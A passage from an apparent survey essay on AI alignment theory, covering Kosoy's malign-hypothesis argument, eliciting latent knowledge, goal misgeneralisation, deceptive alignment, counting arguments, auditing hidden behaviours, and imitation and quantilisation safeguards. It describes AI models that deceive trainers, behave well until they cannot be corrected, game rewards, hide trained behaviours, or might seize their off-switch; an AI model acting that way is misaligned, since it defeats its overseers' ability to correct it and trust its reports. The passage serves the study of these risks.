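Kosoy granted that shared concepts would reduce the data an AI needs, but not that they would protect it from malign simulation hypotheses. Wentworth's theory gives one reason to think they might. The alien's desire for beads has no effect on anything the AI could observe, so a system that keeps only what helps it predict would not need to represent that desire. Such a system might never consider the Truman show interpretation.

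But an AI could arrive at a malign hypothesis by reasoning about where its observations come from. The Holy One in Kosoy's fairy tale probably understood very well what wizards want, but it was mistaken about whom it was meant to serve. A good concept of human values would not prevent that mistake, because the AI could understand exactly what the woman wants and still believe that somebody else is its user. Whether systems that learn natural abstractions would also ask where their observations come from depends on how they reason about their own situation, which Wentworth's argument does not cover.

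### Eliciting latent knowledge

Even if an AI has the right concept, people need a way to access it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a closely related problem. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI predicts what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions, and another part searches for actions that lead to good-looking footage. Those actions could include tampering with the cameras while a thief takes the diamond. The predictor has to model the tampering to predict the footage correctly, but the footage doesn't show it.

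Designers could add a reporter, a component that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond safe?" They would train it on simple cases where people know the answer, but two very different reporters would get all of those cases right. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the announcement of a contest on the problem, calls one of them direct translation, in which the reporter translates what the AI knows about the diamond into human terms. It calls the other the human simulator, which translates only the observations and then works out what a human who saw them would conclude. If a thief swaps the diamond for a picture in front of the camera, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

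The human simulator is a version of what Wentworth feared, an AI that learns how people produce their answers. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives the hypothetical example of asking such a system for an important insight. The system replies that your outgroup causes all your problems, because you are likely to believe it.

ARC looked for a solution by playing a game in which a "builder" proposes a way of training the reporter and a "breaker" looks for a case in which it fails. ARC's *ELK prize results* describe one proposal that uses pairs of worlds with identical footage. In one world the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has hacked the camera and taken the diamond. A human simulator gives the same answers in both, so the designers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could earn this reward without answering truthfully, by reacting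 to any difference in the predictor's internal state.

Later researchers looked for knowledge inside real networks. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced 12 datasets and a set of language models trained to make systematic errors. The researchers wanted to find patterns in a model's internal activity that follow the truth even when its output does not. In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues trained language models to explain the internal activity of other models, and Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" meant to be honest by design. Researchers can run tests of this kind because they already know the right answers, but nobody has such answers for what a person values.

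No general solution existed by mid-2026, when Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that one kind of solution cannot exist. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is what the AI itself considers most probable. In one of their examples, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and an AI learns to predict the labels. It could learn to judge the code itself or to predict what the engineer would say. These methods give different answers only when the code has faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

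If the engineer makes mistakes in training and the AI can learn their pattern, the AI with the best score is always one that copies those mistakes, because an honest AI loses points whenever the engineer is wrong. This supports Wentworth's view that ratings are safer if the AI cannot learn what causes the errors in them.

If the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some later, an honest AI and an imitator get the same score. A training method that uses only the score may then produce either one. Friedl and colleagues conclude that no method based only on feedback about an AI's behaviour can guarantee honesty, even if all the feedback is correct.

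The theorem does not establish how likely an imitator is, and it leaves open two possible solutions. Designers could examine the AI's internal workings as well as its answers, or find a training method that favours honest systems for some other reason. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its designers describe the world with the same variables. Without this assumption the problem is harder, since ARC regarded translation between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

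This problem has the same form as Kosoy's, because the training answers are observable but do not determine which reporter produced them. But someone with better access could usually check the hidden facts. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose position astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846, one degree from the predicted position. People could likewise open the vault and look for the diamond, whereas no instrument shows someone's values without an assumption about what its readings mean.

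The two problems also differ in what the AI believes. The AI that guards the vault knows the truth, and people need it to tell them, but Kosoy's AI may believe something false. If a malign hypothesis has convinced it that the woman wants beads, an honest reporter will say that she wants beads, while a human simulator will say that she loved her father. The honest answer would not correct the AI's belief, but anyone who heard it would know that something had gone badly wrong. They could then stop the AI, provided they asked before it did anything irreversible. A malign agent could avoid detection by choosing a more plausible error, such as slightly exaggerating how much she values comfort over independence, which even her friends might believe.

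## How far the argument carries over to trained neural networks

Kosoy's argument is about a learner that gives a weight to each of many hypotheses, whereas a neural network has no list of hypotheses. It is a formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. The usual training method, gradient descent, measures the network's error on the training data, changes each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times, ending with one setting of the parameters.

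Even so, most of the argument has a counterpart for neural networks. As UK AISI notes in its research agenda, infinitely many functions match the training data but differ on other inputs. Which of these a network learns depends on the inductive bias of training, which is its tendency to reach some solutions more readily than others. This bias comes from the network's design, the training method and the order of the data, among other things.

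| A learner that weighs hypotheses | A network trained by gradient descent |
|---|---|
| A hypothesis | A setting of the parameters |
| The likelihood, which measures fit to the data | The error on the training data |
| The prior, which decides between hypotheses that fit equally well | The inductive bias of training |
| A malign hypothesis | A network with a goal of its own, which does well in training because that serves its goal |

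Researchers call the case in the last row deceptive alignment. Suppose a bank trains a network to manage its customers' savings, and the network accidentally acquires the goal of owning as much gold as possible. If the network can predict that the bank would retrain it for buying gold, it has a reason to invest sensibly until nobody can correct it. During training, its outputs are the same as those of a network whose goal is to help the customers, so gradient descent has no error to correct.

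In the thread under Wentworth's *Alignment By Default*, Evan Hubinger pointed out that a network can represent human values in its model of the world without adopting them. Wentworth's 70% estimate was only for the chance that a network represents those values, and a deceptive network also needs to represent them well.

Kosoy's argument carries over only partly to trained networks. A Bayesian learner keeps every hypothesis, so a malign one with a tiny weight can still change a decision by implying enormous stakes. Training produces a single network, so if the chance of getting a deceptive one is one in a million, its goal has no influence in 999,999 cases out of a million. The bank's network also got its goal by accident, whereas the agents in Kosoy's malign hypotheses choose the errors that would benefit them.

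Kosoy's original argument could still apply to the reasoning inside a network. A network that sincerely wanted to help its user might, like the Holy One, wonder where its inputs come from and conclude that its real user is a simulator. Theorists cannot yet say much about this case, because their guarantees mostly concern ideal learners. UK AISI lists as an open question whether anyone can devise a prior that favours simple hypotheses but is efficient enough for a real computer to use, so that the guarantees would apply to real systems.

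### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Experimenters have found the ambiguity itself in trained networks. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When the experimenters moved the coin to random places, the agent still skilfully reached the right-hand end and usually ignored the coin.

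The agent had learned to "go right", which fitted the training levels as well as "get the coin" did. Langosco and his co-authors call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They compare it to the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, except that here the programmers had specified the reward correctly.

A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the coin in 59.13% of levels when the coin was in a random place. Even a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, because an agent that runs through a level often hits the coin by accident. The small difference may only show that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

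Langosco and his co-authors found that agents did much better when just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere. The data ruled out "go to the end" but not "search the rightmost fifth", which would have scored just as well in training. The bias of training favoured "get the coin" over the other goals that still fitted.

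An agent can also come to value something that was only useful as a means. In another of Langosco's experiments, agents in a maze earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key made sense. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless and collecting them delayed the reward.

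*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a similar failure in language models trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. The models learned to choose by position instead of working out the answer, and their behaviour also changed on data outside the training set.

Reward learning has a related problem when the people giving feedback cannot see everything. Leon Lang and colleagues analysed this case mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) and found conditions under which training on such feedback leads an AI to make its performance look better than it is, or to waste effort on impressing its evaluators. Knowing exactly what the evaluators can see helps, but their feedback may still fit more than one reward function.

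These results support the counterpart of Kosoy's second premise, that several solutions agree on the training data but differ in their goals. They give less support to her fourth premise. An experimenter can find out whether an agent's goal is the coin or the right-hand end just by moving the coin, but two hypotheses about a user's values may predict the same result for every experiment the AI could ever do.

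### What training tends to select

Since the data fit several goals, much depends on how regular the bias of training is. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects in small mazes. Each object had a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. All the agents learned to pursue one object, and 96 of them then went through a second stage of training with another goal. Brown and Young then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes that no agent had encountered. They put both objects in the same maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, using 100 mazes per pair.

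Training had given the agents no reason to have consistent preferences among unfamiliar objects, but they mostly did. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score(B) − score(A))),

which is the Boltzmann model that many IRL methods use for people. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and then predicted which object the agent would choose more often in the remaining quarter. They were right 89.73% of the time.

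The agents' preferences also depended on their training history. An agent trained to pursue one object and then another still valued the first object's features, even if the second did not share them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the second object's new features. Brown and Young predicted much of this with a simple model in which training on one object raises the value of others according to how similar they are. The model used 57 adjustable numbers for 298 agents, each of which had 4.8 million parameters. Even when they fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it predicted the preferences of agents trained in two.

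This is encouraging for anyone who wants to measure the counterpart of a prior, but the bias can vary with the set-up. Brown and Young's agents tended to favour shape over colour. Langosco and his co-authors trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, choosing colour over shape. In both cases the programmers had specified the reward correctly, but the reward did not distinguish between pursuing a colour and pursuing a shape. Brown and Young also used only one type of network and one kind of task, and trained each agent once.

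A regular bias can also favour a bad result. Language models sometimes become broadly misaligned after further training on a narrow task, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules on one such task and found no strong runs that fitted the training data equally well and left the model better aligned in general. Better solutions may still exist. The models' internal activity before the narrow training also helped to predict how aligned their answers would be afterwards, so the outcome was not due only to chance.

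Designers can try to change the bias. Ordinary training maximises average reward, so an agent can neglect rare levels where its goal and the intended one call for different behaviour. Training for minimax regret aims to reduce the agent's largest shortfall on any kind of level, so those levels count even though they are rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports promising results but concludes that current versions do not always prevent goal misgeneralization.

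Experiments on trained networks have therefore documented underdetermination, but none has found a hypothesis that serves the interests of an outside simulator. The CoinRun agent had no plan to mislead anyone, and nobody gained when it ran past the coin. Such a failure makes Kosoy's second premise more credible for real systems but provides very little evidence about her third.

### The dispute over counting arguments

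Whether training would select a deceptive network is a separate question. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* gives one argument that it would. On this argument, a non-scheming network needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal and behave well for strategic reasons. Because more goals would produce schemers, we should expect training to produce one, other things equal.

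In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything general. They describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, about one in 100,000 of the 100 million possible sums. Almost all functions that fit those examples give wrong answers to nearly all the other sums, yet networks do learn to add.

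This is true even though bad solutions are available to the network. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who searched for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but fail on new data. They found many that were right less than 53% of the time on new data, where guessing would give 50%. These networks had parameters close to those of the network that ordinary training found, which was right 98.5% of the time.

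Belrose and Pope conclude that a count of solutions is useless unless one knows how likely training is to reach each one. They argue that what is known about these likelihoods is evidence against scheming. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle sign that it can get away with misbehaving. They suspect that fears of scheming derive from Christiano's argument about the Solomonoff prior, which they think has nothing to do with real networks. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

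In the discussion of the post, Hubinger and Steven Byrnes replied that one should count programs instead of functions. A simple function needs only a short program, which leaves room for extra code that does nothing, so a huge number of programs of a given length compute it. If every program of that length counts equally, simple functions get most of the weight, and the count correctly predicts that networks will learn to add. On this view, counting arguments and simplicity arguments are the same, and the addition example refutes only the version that counts functions.

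Byrnes thinks the better version still favours schemers, because "the goal is helpfulness" is a longer specification than "the goal is" followed by whatever happens to be in memory. He assumes a network that can already plan and deceive. Almost any goal gives such a network a reason to behave well in training, so these goals fit the training data equally well. He accepts that such planning and deception were far beyond the CoinRun agents, and that counting would be negligible evidence if scheming were impossible for some other reason. He also accepts that deception takes extra computation, since a schemer must track both the truth and its cover story, but thinks this may matter very little.

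One reviewer of the post was not persuaded and cited CoinRun as evidence. An astronomical number of strange goals fit a training set in which 2% of the coins are in random places, but the agents still learned to get the coin. Another participant replied, without giving a figure, that on any reasonable estimate of the bias, the unwanted solutions still far outweigh the wanted ones. The reviewer, who gave no figure either, asked why deep learning then works for recognising images or following instructions.

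Belrose and Pope are right that the number of possible schemers proves nothing by itself. But their evidence is weaker than their estimate of 0.1% suggests, because it comes mostly from tasks where people know the right answers and can test for them. A deceptive network would give the right answers on those tests too. The other side has no measurement either. Carlsmith complains that writers on this subject are often vague about what simplicity means and how gradient descent is supposed to select for it. Hubinger measures it by the length of the code for an algorithm, but nobody has shown that training favours short code in the way the argument needs. The dispute was still going on in May 2026, when *counting arguments in ai safety* restated the general form of such arguments. Much as in the dispute over the Solomonoff prior, each side can name the quantity that matters but can't calculate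 it.

Belrose and Pope also question whether there is always a fact about what a network, or an animal, really wants. A frog snaps at flies, which are usually small black dots. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought there had to be a fact about whether the frog aims at flies or at dots. Belrose and Pope think that talk of goals only summarises patterns of behaviour, so a creature's goal cannot change unless its behaviour would also change in some possible situation.

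If this is true of people as well, it removes some of the rivals in Kosoy's second premise. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed account of a man, in which he hates everything he seems to love, predicts the same behaviour in every possible situation, so it would just be an odd description of the same values. But the view does not remove the Truman show interpretation, because the alien who plays a loving daughter would behave differently if the simulation's owners set her free, and the AI never observes that situation.

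### Inferring a network's goal from its behaviour

Someone who doesn't know which goal a network has learned can try to infer it from the network's behaviour. This is inverse reinforcement learning applied to a network instead of a person, and it has the same difficulty. Langosco and his co-authors use Bayes' rule to infer the goal, so the answer again depends on a prior. Even their CoinRun agent could have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level instead of simply going right, and they needed further experiments to support "go right".

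Other researchers have applied the method to language models after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings of a model's answers supply the reward. *IR$^3$* (2026) compares a model's answers before and after this training. For each prompt, it mixes one answer from the later model with several from the earlier one, and fits a reward function that can pick out the later answer. The paper acknowledges that many reward functions could produce the same model, and aims only for one that explains the change in behaviour faithfully. *Learning from Failures* (2025) also acknowledges this, and tries to narrow the range of possible reward functions by giving special attention to failures instead of treating all comparisons between answers alike.

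In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well an investigator can identify a behaviour trained into a model. They instilled 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, each in two ways. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit to the behaviour, which gave 56 models. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

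With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which gave the model many varied fragments of text to continue, raised this to 58.0%. With that tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but the tool helped much less with models that had learned it from demonstrations. Tools for examining a model's internal activity did worse than the best ways of prompting it.

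The investigator was a fairly small model, so a stronger one might do better. But ten guesses is generous, and a habit such as flattery is easier to notice than a long-term goal. Sheshadri and his colleagues could also check every guess because they had chosen the behaviours themselves. Nobody knows in advance what goal a network has acquired by accident, so an investigator would have to confirm a guess by using it to predict what the network does next.

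## Learning only what can be checked, and acting with caution

Designers could sidestep Kosoy's argument by having an AI learn what its user would do in each situation, and do that, instead of inferring the user's values. Actions are observable, so the AI can check a prediction by letting the user decide and watching what they do. The user's values still shape the actions that the AI learns to predict.

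### Imitation and amplification

Suppose a hospital pharmacist approves or rejects every prescription doctors write. An AI imitates her by predicting her decision on each prescription and making it for her. A malign hypothesis might be that she is an alien who cares only about glass beads. Believing this does no harm as long as the hypothesis predicts her decisions correctly, because the AI will still approve and reject the same prescriptions she would.

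Imitation saves the pharmacist time, but the AI's decisions are no better than hers. Christiano proposed iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) to get better decisions while still relying only on predictions of what people would do. It alternates two steps.

1. Amplification: a person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of the current AI. She divides the question into parts, gives each copy a part, and combines their answers.
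2. Distillation: the designers train a new AI to predict the answers that the person and her assistants produced together, so that it can give such answers quickly by itself.

The new AI becomes the assistant in the next round. If the pharmacist has to plan for a flu epidemic, one copy of the AI might estimate the number of patients, another the drugs they will need, and a third how long suppliers will take to deliver. After many rounds, the AI should predict the answers of an enormous team in which every member can delegate to others. Theorists call the ideal version of this team HCH. In each round, people can check a prediction by having the pharmacist and her assistants answer the question themselves.

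### Asking when the hypotheses disagree

Predicting actions doesn't remove malign hypotheses, and a single false prediction could lead to an irreversible mistake. Kosoy suggested to Wentworth a defence for IDA-style protocols that combines a good prior with a confidence threshold. The AI keeps every hypothesis whose weight is above a cutoff. If they all predict the same action, it takes that action. If they have a major disagreement, it lets the user decide and updates on what the user does.

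Suppose the AI in the pharmacy has a cutoff of 1% and keeps three hypotheses. Under the true hypothesis, the pharmacist checks the dose and whether the drug interacts dangerously with the patient's other medicines. Under a mistaken one, she checks only the dose. The malign one matches the true one except that she would approve a fatal dose for the health minister, whose death would suit the agents behind the hypothesis.

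| Prescription | True (10%) | Mistaken (60%) | Malign (30%) | What the AI does | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in every way | Approve | Approve | Approve | Approves it | 10%, 60%, 30% |
| Safe dose, dangerous combination | Reject | Approve | Reject | Queries her, and she rejects it | 25%, 0%, 75% |
| Fatal dose for the minister | Reject | Ruled out | Approve | Queries her, and she rejects it | 100%, 0%, 0% |

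When the minister's prescription arrives, the malign hypothesis is three times as probable as the true one, so an AI that acted on its best guess would kill him. With the threshold rule, the true hypothesis only has to stay above the cutoff, even if it isn't the most probable.

The rule also changes when the malign hypothesis loses weight for its false prediction. Kosoy had worried that such a hypothesis could lead the AI to take one irreversible action, and would lose weight only after the damage was done. Under this rule, the false prediction itself triggers the query, so the hypothesis loses weight before the AI acts on it.

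The same rule doesn't work for values. If an AI is unsure whether the woman who nursed her father is a loving daughter or an alien who wants glass beads, it can ask her before it melts down the hospital's windows. But both hypotheses predict that she will say no, so her answer leaves the AI just as unsure about the next window. It could ask and obey her every time, but then its theory of her values would contribute nothing. If it ever acts on that theory without asking, it will still give the alien hypothesis as much weight as before. Kosoy thought corruption made this worse, since an AI that tries to serve her values may find reasons to change her answers.

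### The theorem of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that a version of the threshold rule works for imitation even if the situation never restarts to give the AI a second chance. Earlier proofs about imitation had assumed that it does restart.

The AI starts with a list of possible policies for the demonstrator, the person it imitates, and gives each a prior weight. The list may be infinite. A policy gives the probability of each action after any possible history, so the demonstrator can act partly at random and change over time. The AI updates the weights only on the demonstrator's decisions. It ranks the policies by posterior weight and keeps a policy if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that policy and all those ranked above it. For example, suppose α is 0.1 and three policies have posterior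 weights of 75%, 20% and 5%. The AI keeps the 20% policy because a tenth of 95% is 9.5%, and drops the 5% policy because a tenth of 100% is 10%.

For each action a, the AI then uses the lowest probability that any of these policies gives it:

P(the AI takes a by itself) = min π(a), over the policies π that it keeps.

The AI queries the demonstrator with the probability it hasn't assigned to its own actions. If one policy gives a 90% chance that the pharmacist approves a prescription and another gives 60%, the AI approves it with probability 60%, rejects it with probability 10% and queries her with probability 30%.

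As long as the AI keeps the true policy, its own chance of taking an action can't exceed the demonstrator's. The demonstrator may also choose that action when queried, which adds at most the same amount again. So at any one step, no action is more than twice as likely as if the demonstrator had been in charge. These factors can multiply over many steps, so a theorem is needed.

Cohen and colleagues show that the true policy stays on the kept list for ever with probability at least

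1 − α / w(true).

Designers should therefore set α well below the prior weight of the true policy. They also prove a limit on the queries. If θ is the probability of a query at a given step and there are A possible actions, then the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

A × α⁻³ × (24 / w(true) + 12).

An endless sum can be finite only if its terms shrink, so queries become rarer, although they may never stop altogether.

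The main result is that if an event would have been very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, it is also unlikely to happen under the AI while the true policy is still on the list. The bound on this probability approaches zero as the event's probability under the demonstrator does, though only slowly. It doesn't depend on how bad the event would be. A malign hypothesis that implies enormous stakes can dominate the decisions of an AI that averages over hypotheses, but this AI doesn't use stakes to make decisions.

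The theorem assumes that the true policy is on the list. Cohen and colleagues consider this unrealistic in many settings, since a computer model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. The result about events also assumes that the setting is fair, meaning that an action has the same effects whether the AI or the demonstrator chose it. Designers must also choose α without knowing the prior weight of the true policy, and Cohen and colleagues have no general advice on how to estimate it.

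The bound on queries is very weak. Suppose there are two possible actions, the true policy has a prior weight of 1 in 1,000, and α is 1 in 100,000. The true policy then stays on the list with probability at least 99%, but the bound on the sum of θ³ is about 5 × 10¹⁹. An AI that made a billion decisions a second could query the demonstrator on every one for some 1,500 years without exceeding the bound. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better bound is possible.

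Results were much better in a toy example. An AI imitated a travel agent who chose restaurants for three fussy clients, starting with about half a million models of her. Clients quit once there was strong evidence that someone was choosing the wrong way; for example, a client who always wanted a Michelin star would quit after one restaurant without one. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which brought a request, the AI queried the agent about 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs. But the true model was one of the half million, and none of the models was deceptive.

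### How many questions the user must answer

Readers of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the forum post that announced the theorem, argued about whether the number of queries could ever be acceptable. One reader described a hard case with N equally likely hypotheses about a person, only one of which is correct, and N dangerous decisions. On one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the false hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a different false hypothesis disagrees with the rest, which are right. At first, the AI therefore finds one hypothesis disagreeing with all the others on every decision, and because that hypothesis may be the true one, the AI has to query the person all N times. The number of queries is thus inversely proportional to the prior weight of the truth, which this reader thought was probably below 2^(−10¹⁴).

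One of the paper's authors accepted the example but thought it unrealistic. Most false hypotheses are wrong about ordinary things, so early queries rule out a large share of them. The only ones that survive can predict the person well and make wrong predictions only at the right moment. The number of queries should then depend mainly on their weight relative to the true hypothesis.

A participant in the thread made this more precise with a simpler rule for yes-or-no decisions by a person whose behaviour is predictable. The participant assumed that the malign hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most ε and that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ. The AI discards every hypothesis with a prior weight below δ. For each decision, it adds up the prior weights of the unrefuted hypotheses on each side. It acts only if one side leads by more than ε or the other has no support,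 and otherwise queries the person. When it does act, removing every malign hypothesis could not change the decision.

When it queries, the two sides are nearly equal, so the answer removes about half the weight. After about log₂(1/ε) queries, the remaining weight is roughly as small as ε. From then on, each query removes at least one hypothesis with a weight of δ or more, so at most about ε/δ further queries are possible. The total is therefore roughly

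log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ.

If ε is 1% and δ is 1 in 100,000, this is about 7 + 1,000 queries, which a busy pharmacist could answer in a few weeks. But if the malign hypotheses have 2^100 times the weight of the true one, she could never answer all the queries needed. One participant thought there was a significant probability that the ratio was at least that large, since an extra 100 bits is very little in a model a trillion bits long.

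The paper's author guessed that malign hypotheses are longer than honest ones, because they must predict the person and decide when to deceive. The other participant replied that part of a program can be more complex than the whole, for instance when a short program generates a longer one and runs it. Xu's example of ordinary Python inside an awkward language illustrates the same point. The dispute over Kosoy's third premise recurs here, except that heavily weighted malign hypotheses now waste the user's time instead of causing a disaster.

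They also disagreed about how malign agents would time their false predictions. One query would expose a billion of them if they all lied at the same moment, but the user would have to answer a billion queries if each lied at a different moment. The author thought the agents would have little reason to spread out their lies, because an agent that lied early would be exposed while others benefited from the user's exhaustion. Other participants thought the agents might cooperate anyway, or might compete to lie when a query was least likely.

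The rule also requires the AI to consult many hypotheses on every decision. Ordinary training produces one network, and one participant expected efficient algorithms in general to run one hypothesis most of the time. The computation required could therefore also rise by a factor of ε/δ.

### What imitation costs

An AI that copies the pharmacist won't discover a drug that she couldn't. IDA is meant to overcome this, but a team of imitated people might have bad aims even if every member is decent. They could pass on each other's mistakes, or divide a question so finely that no one notices where the answer is leading. One participant in the thread thought HCH was probably not aligned, even if a computer could simulate it faithfully. A large team also needs very reliable members. If imitation adds a one-in-ten-million chance that each of a million members does something disastrous, the chance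 that at least one does is nearly 10%.

The threshold rule assumes that querying is always safe. The participant who proposed the simpler rule said this assumption "can and should be questioned". A self-driving car that can't tell whether its owner would brake has no time to ask. A pharmacist may be asleep when a patient urgently needs a drug. Another participant worried that many careful AIs might all stop to ask at the same moment, which could be when people need them most.

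Actions that are each harmless can also be harmful in combination. Suppose one hypothesis is that the pharmacist gives a patient the full daily dose in the morning, and another is that she gives it in the evening. Either plan is safe, but an AI that follows the first in the morning and the second in the evening gives the patient twice the daily dose. This could happen under a rule that only requires the AI to follow some harmless hypothesis at each step. Cohen and colleagues' rule reduces the danger by making the AI query the pharmacist when the two plans differ.

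Kosoy told Wentworth that designers would also have to deal with "non-Cartesian attack vectors" and that she had some ideas. The theorem does not cover these attacks because it assumes that the AI affects the world only through the actions it chooses. A real AI is a physical computer, which uses electricity, gives off heat and may have faults that a cleverly designed calculation could exploit. A malign hypothesis that the AI runs as a program might affect the world in one of these ways without making any false prediction.

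The fairness assumption can fail too, because "the user takes action a" and "the AI takes action a" are physically different events. If a colleague double-checks the pharmacist's approvals but not the AI's, the AI can copy the pharmacist's decisions exactly and still let more errors through. An agent inside a hypothesis could look for situations where this difference matters.

### Judging the AI by the user's own beliefs

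Kosoy has also considered proposals that would let an AI do more than imitate. One is Hippocratic timeline-driven learning (HDTL), which takes its name from the doctor's duty to do no harm. It compares a future in which the AI acts with one in which the user carries on alone, and judges both by the user's own beliefs about what would happen. Roughly, the AI should satisfy

E_user[value if the AI acts] ≥ E_user[value if the user acts alone] − a small allowance,

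where E_user is an average over outcomes, weighted by how likely the user thinks they are. The AI can still exceed the user's abilities. A chess player who expects a program's moves to win more games than her own already has a reason to follow its advice, even if she couldn't have found the moves herself.

Learning theory usually measures an AI's regret against the best agent that knows the true environment. In a related idea, Kosoy suggested measuring it against the best agent that has all of the user's knowledge. The AI would then not have to be right about things that no user could know or explain. But the user's knowledge includes a view of which situations are good, and the AI can learn that knowledge only from what the user says and does. A malign hypothesis could therefore misrepresent the user's beliefs as easily as the user's values, unless the way the user and the AI communicate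 prevents it.

Kosoy distinguishes HDTL, a property she wants an algorithm to have, from any algorithm that has it. Byrnes doubted that specifying the property and finding the algorithm are such separate problems. He expected that an AI able to invent new concepts would need curiosity and planning of its own, and thought it might then try to seize control of its off-switch. He thought any proof that such an AI performs well would have to include a proof that it is aligned. Kosoy answered that brains and deep learning show that powerful learning algorithms exist, and that their generality suggests a fairly simple mathematical description of what they learn well. Neither had such a proof, so they were disagreeing about what a future one would have to establish.

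Kosoy later leaned towards a general way for the user and the AI to communicate that includes explanations in ordinary language, with quantilisation to avoid harmful messages. A quantiliser starts from a distribution of typical options, such as messages that a human adviser might send. It ranks them by how good they seem, keeps the best fraction q and picks from it at random. An option with probability h in the starting distribution is therefore chosen with probability at most h / q.

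Suppose one in a million typical messages would manipulate the user, and a malign hypothesis has made those messages look better than all the others. An AI that sends the best-looking message will manipulate the user. A quantiliser that keeps the top 1% will do so at most once in 10,000 messages. This limit holds however badly the hypothesis distorts the ranking, so quantilisation gives some protection against false values even when they go undetected.

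The protection weakens over a long conversation. Each message can multiply the chance of a harmful sequence by up to 1/q, so with q at 1%, ten messages can multiply it by up to 10²⁰. The designers also need a safe distribution of typical messages to start from. They could get one by imitating a human adviser, but then the AI has to predict the adviser correctly, which raises the questions about priors and queries again.

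### Caution about values and harms

An AI can also stay uncertain about what the user values and choose an action that no plausible account of those values condemns. Under worst-case choice, it keeps a set V of possible values and picks the action a that maximises

min v(a), over the values v in V.

If the user's real values are in V, the action is at least as good for the user as its lowest score, though that score may not be very high. Suppose an AI is helping the woman nurse her father and takes two accounts of her values seriously.

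| What the AI does | Her real values | The alien's values | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps with the nursing | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Turns the hospital's windows into beads | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The AI makes beads because the malign hypothesis scores everything else at zero. This makes her real values nearly irrelevant, and the hypothesis's probability doesn't matter once it is in the set. A safer rule compares each action with doing nothing, and allows the action only if no account of her values scores it lower. This rule blocks the beads, but it also blocks the nursing if the alien's values score doing nothing at 0.01 and nursing at zero.

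Designers could ask the AI only to avoid harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, studied a guardrail that blocks any proposed action whose risk of harm may be too high. They imagine a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world, though nobody knows which. If the committee adopts the highest estimate of harm that any member gives, its estimate will be at least as high as hers, whereas a vote could go against her.

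Their simpler bound assumes that the data are independent samples from a fixed process. The guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior, so any other theory the guardrail picks must predict at least as much harm. The chosen theory's estimate is then an upper limit on the real risk. However, the proof assumes that no two theories assign the same probabilities to the data, which excludes the rivals that Kosoy is worried about.

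A further bound drops both assumptions and keeps a set of theories by the same rule, with the same α, as the imitation theorem. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, where δ is now the chance of failure that the designers accept, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every moment,

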